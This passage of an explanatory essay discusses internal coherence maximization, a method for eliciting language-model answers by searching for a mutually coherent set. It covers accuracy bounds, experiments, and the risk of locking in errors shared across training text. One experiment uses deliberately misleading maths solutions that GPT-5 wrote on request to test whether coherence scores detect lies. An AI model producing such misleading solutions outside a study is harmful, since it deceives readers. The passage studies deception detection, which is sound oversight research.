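Suppose there are 100,000 questions and 10,000 labels. If the model gives each true answer a probability of 0.999 given the previous ones, b is about 144 and the guaranteed accuracy is 76%. At a probability of 0.99, the guarantee falls to 24%, and at 0.97 there is none. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the model can already predict nearly all the answers, though the method may do much better in practice.

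Qiu and colleagues think a weaker condition is enough in practice. The true set of answers must be more probable under the prior than an average set drawn from it, even if the model doesn't rate every true answer as the most probable one. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that the search will choose the true set, because the search looks for the most probable set and a false one may be more probable still. The researchers say that if the condition fails, the search may choose a set that is coherent but false.

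Their experiments give the theory some support. A search for coherence raised the accuracy of a small Llama model on 100 maths problems from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy averaged 45.9% at the best round of each run, but someone without the answers would not know when to stop.

In another experiment, a very small model evaluated honest and deliberately misleading solutions that GPT-5 had written to difficult maths problems. It assigned higher probabilities to the misleading solutions when it evaluated each one separately. The researchers then calculated how much more probable related solutions were together than separately, which is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure, and the honest solutions scored higher. This suggests that the method may help detect lies, but GPT-5 wrote the misleading solutions on request, so the result may not extend to sincere mistakes.

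A model's answers may also become coherent in something other than their factual claims, such as their style. In an experiment that the researchers call lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly revised its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions in light of one another. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, and by the end the model described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

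### When the training text is wrong

C. I. Lewis held that agreement can amplify the credibility of reports only if each report has a little to begin with. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, the pretrained model supplies a similar initial credibility, but the requirement applies to the whole set of answers, and individual answers can be worse than a guess. With the sun poems, the model had no information about the reader's taste, so coherence had no initial credibility to amplify.

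Lewis also required independent witnesses, but a model's labels all depend on the same training text. As with the patched forecasters, making the labels fit together adds no new information about the world.

Internal coherence maximization can work even when some of the training text is false. It reached 90.9% on questions designed to invite misconceptions, even though the internet is full of them. The training text usually includes corrections of well-known misconceptions too, so a model may predict accurate answers from one another better than it predicts a mixture of popular mistakes.

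The danger is greater when nearly all the text agrees on the mistake. Suppose that a model trained on medical writing from 1980 gives a 95% probability to the theory that excess acid causes most ulcers and 5% to the theory that bacteria do. Ten questions about ulcers all depend on which theory is right. If the model answers each question separately, sampling according to these probabilities, it will give the bacterial answer about one time in twenty, which might make a reader curious. A search for the most coherent set will choose the acid answer to all ten, because that set has a probability of 95%, so the bacterial answer will no longer appear. To reverse this choice, the model would need evidence more than 19 times as probable if bacteria cause most ulcers as if acid does. The results of the antibiotic trials could provide such evidence, but a search through the model's existing beliefs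 could not.
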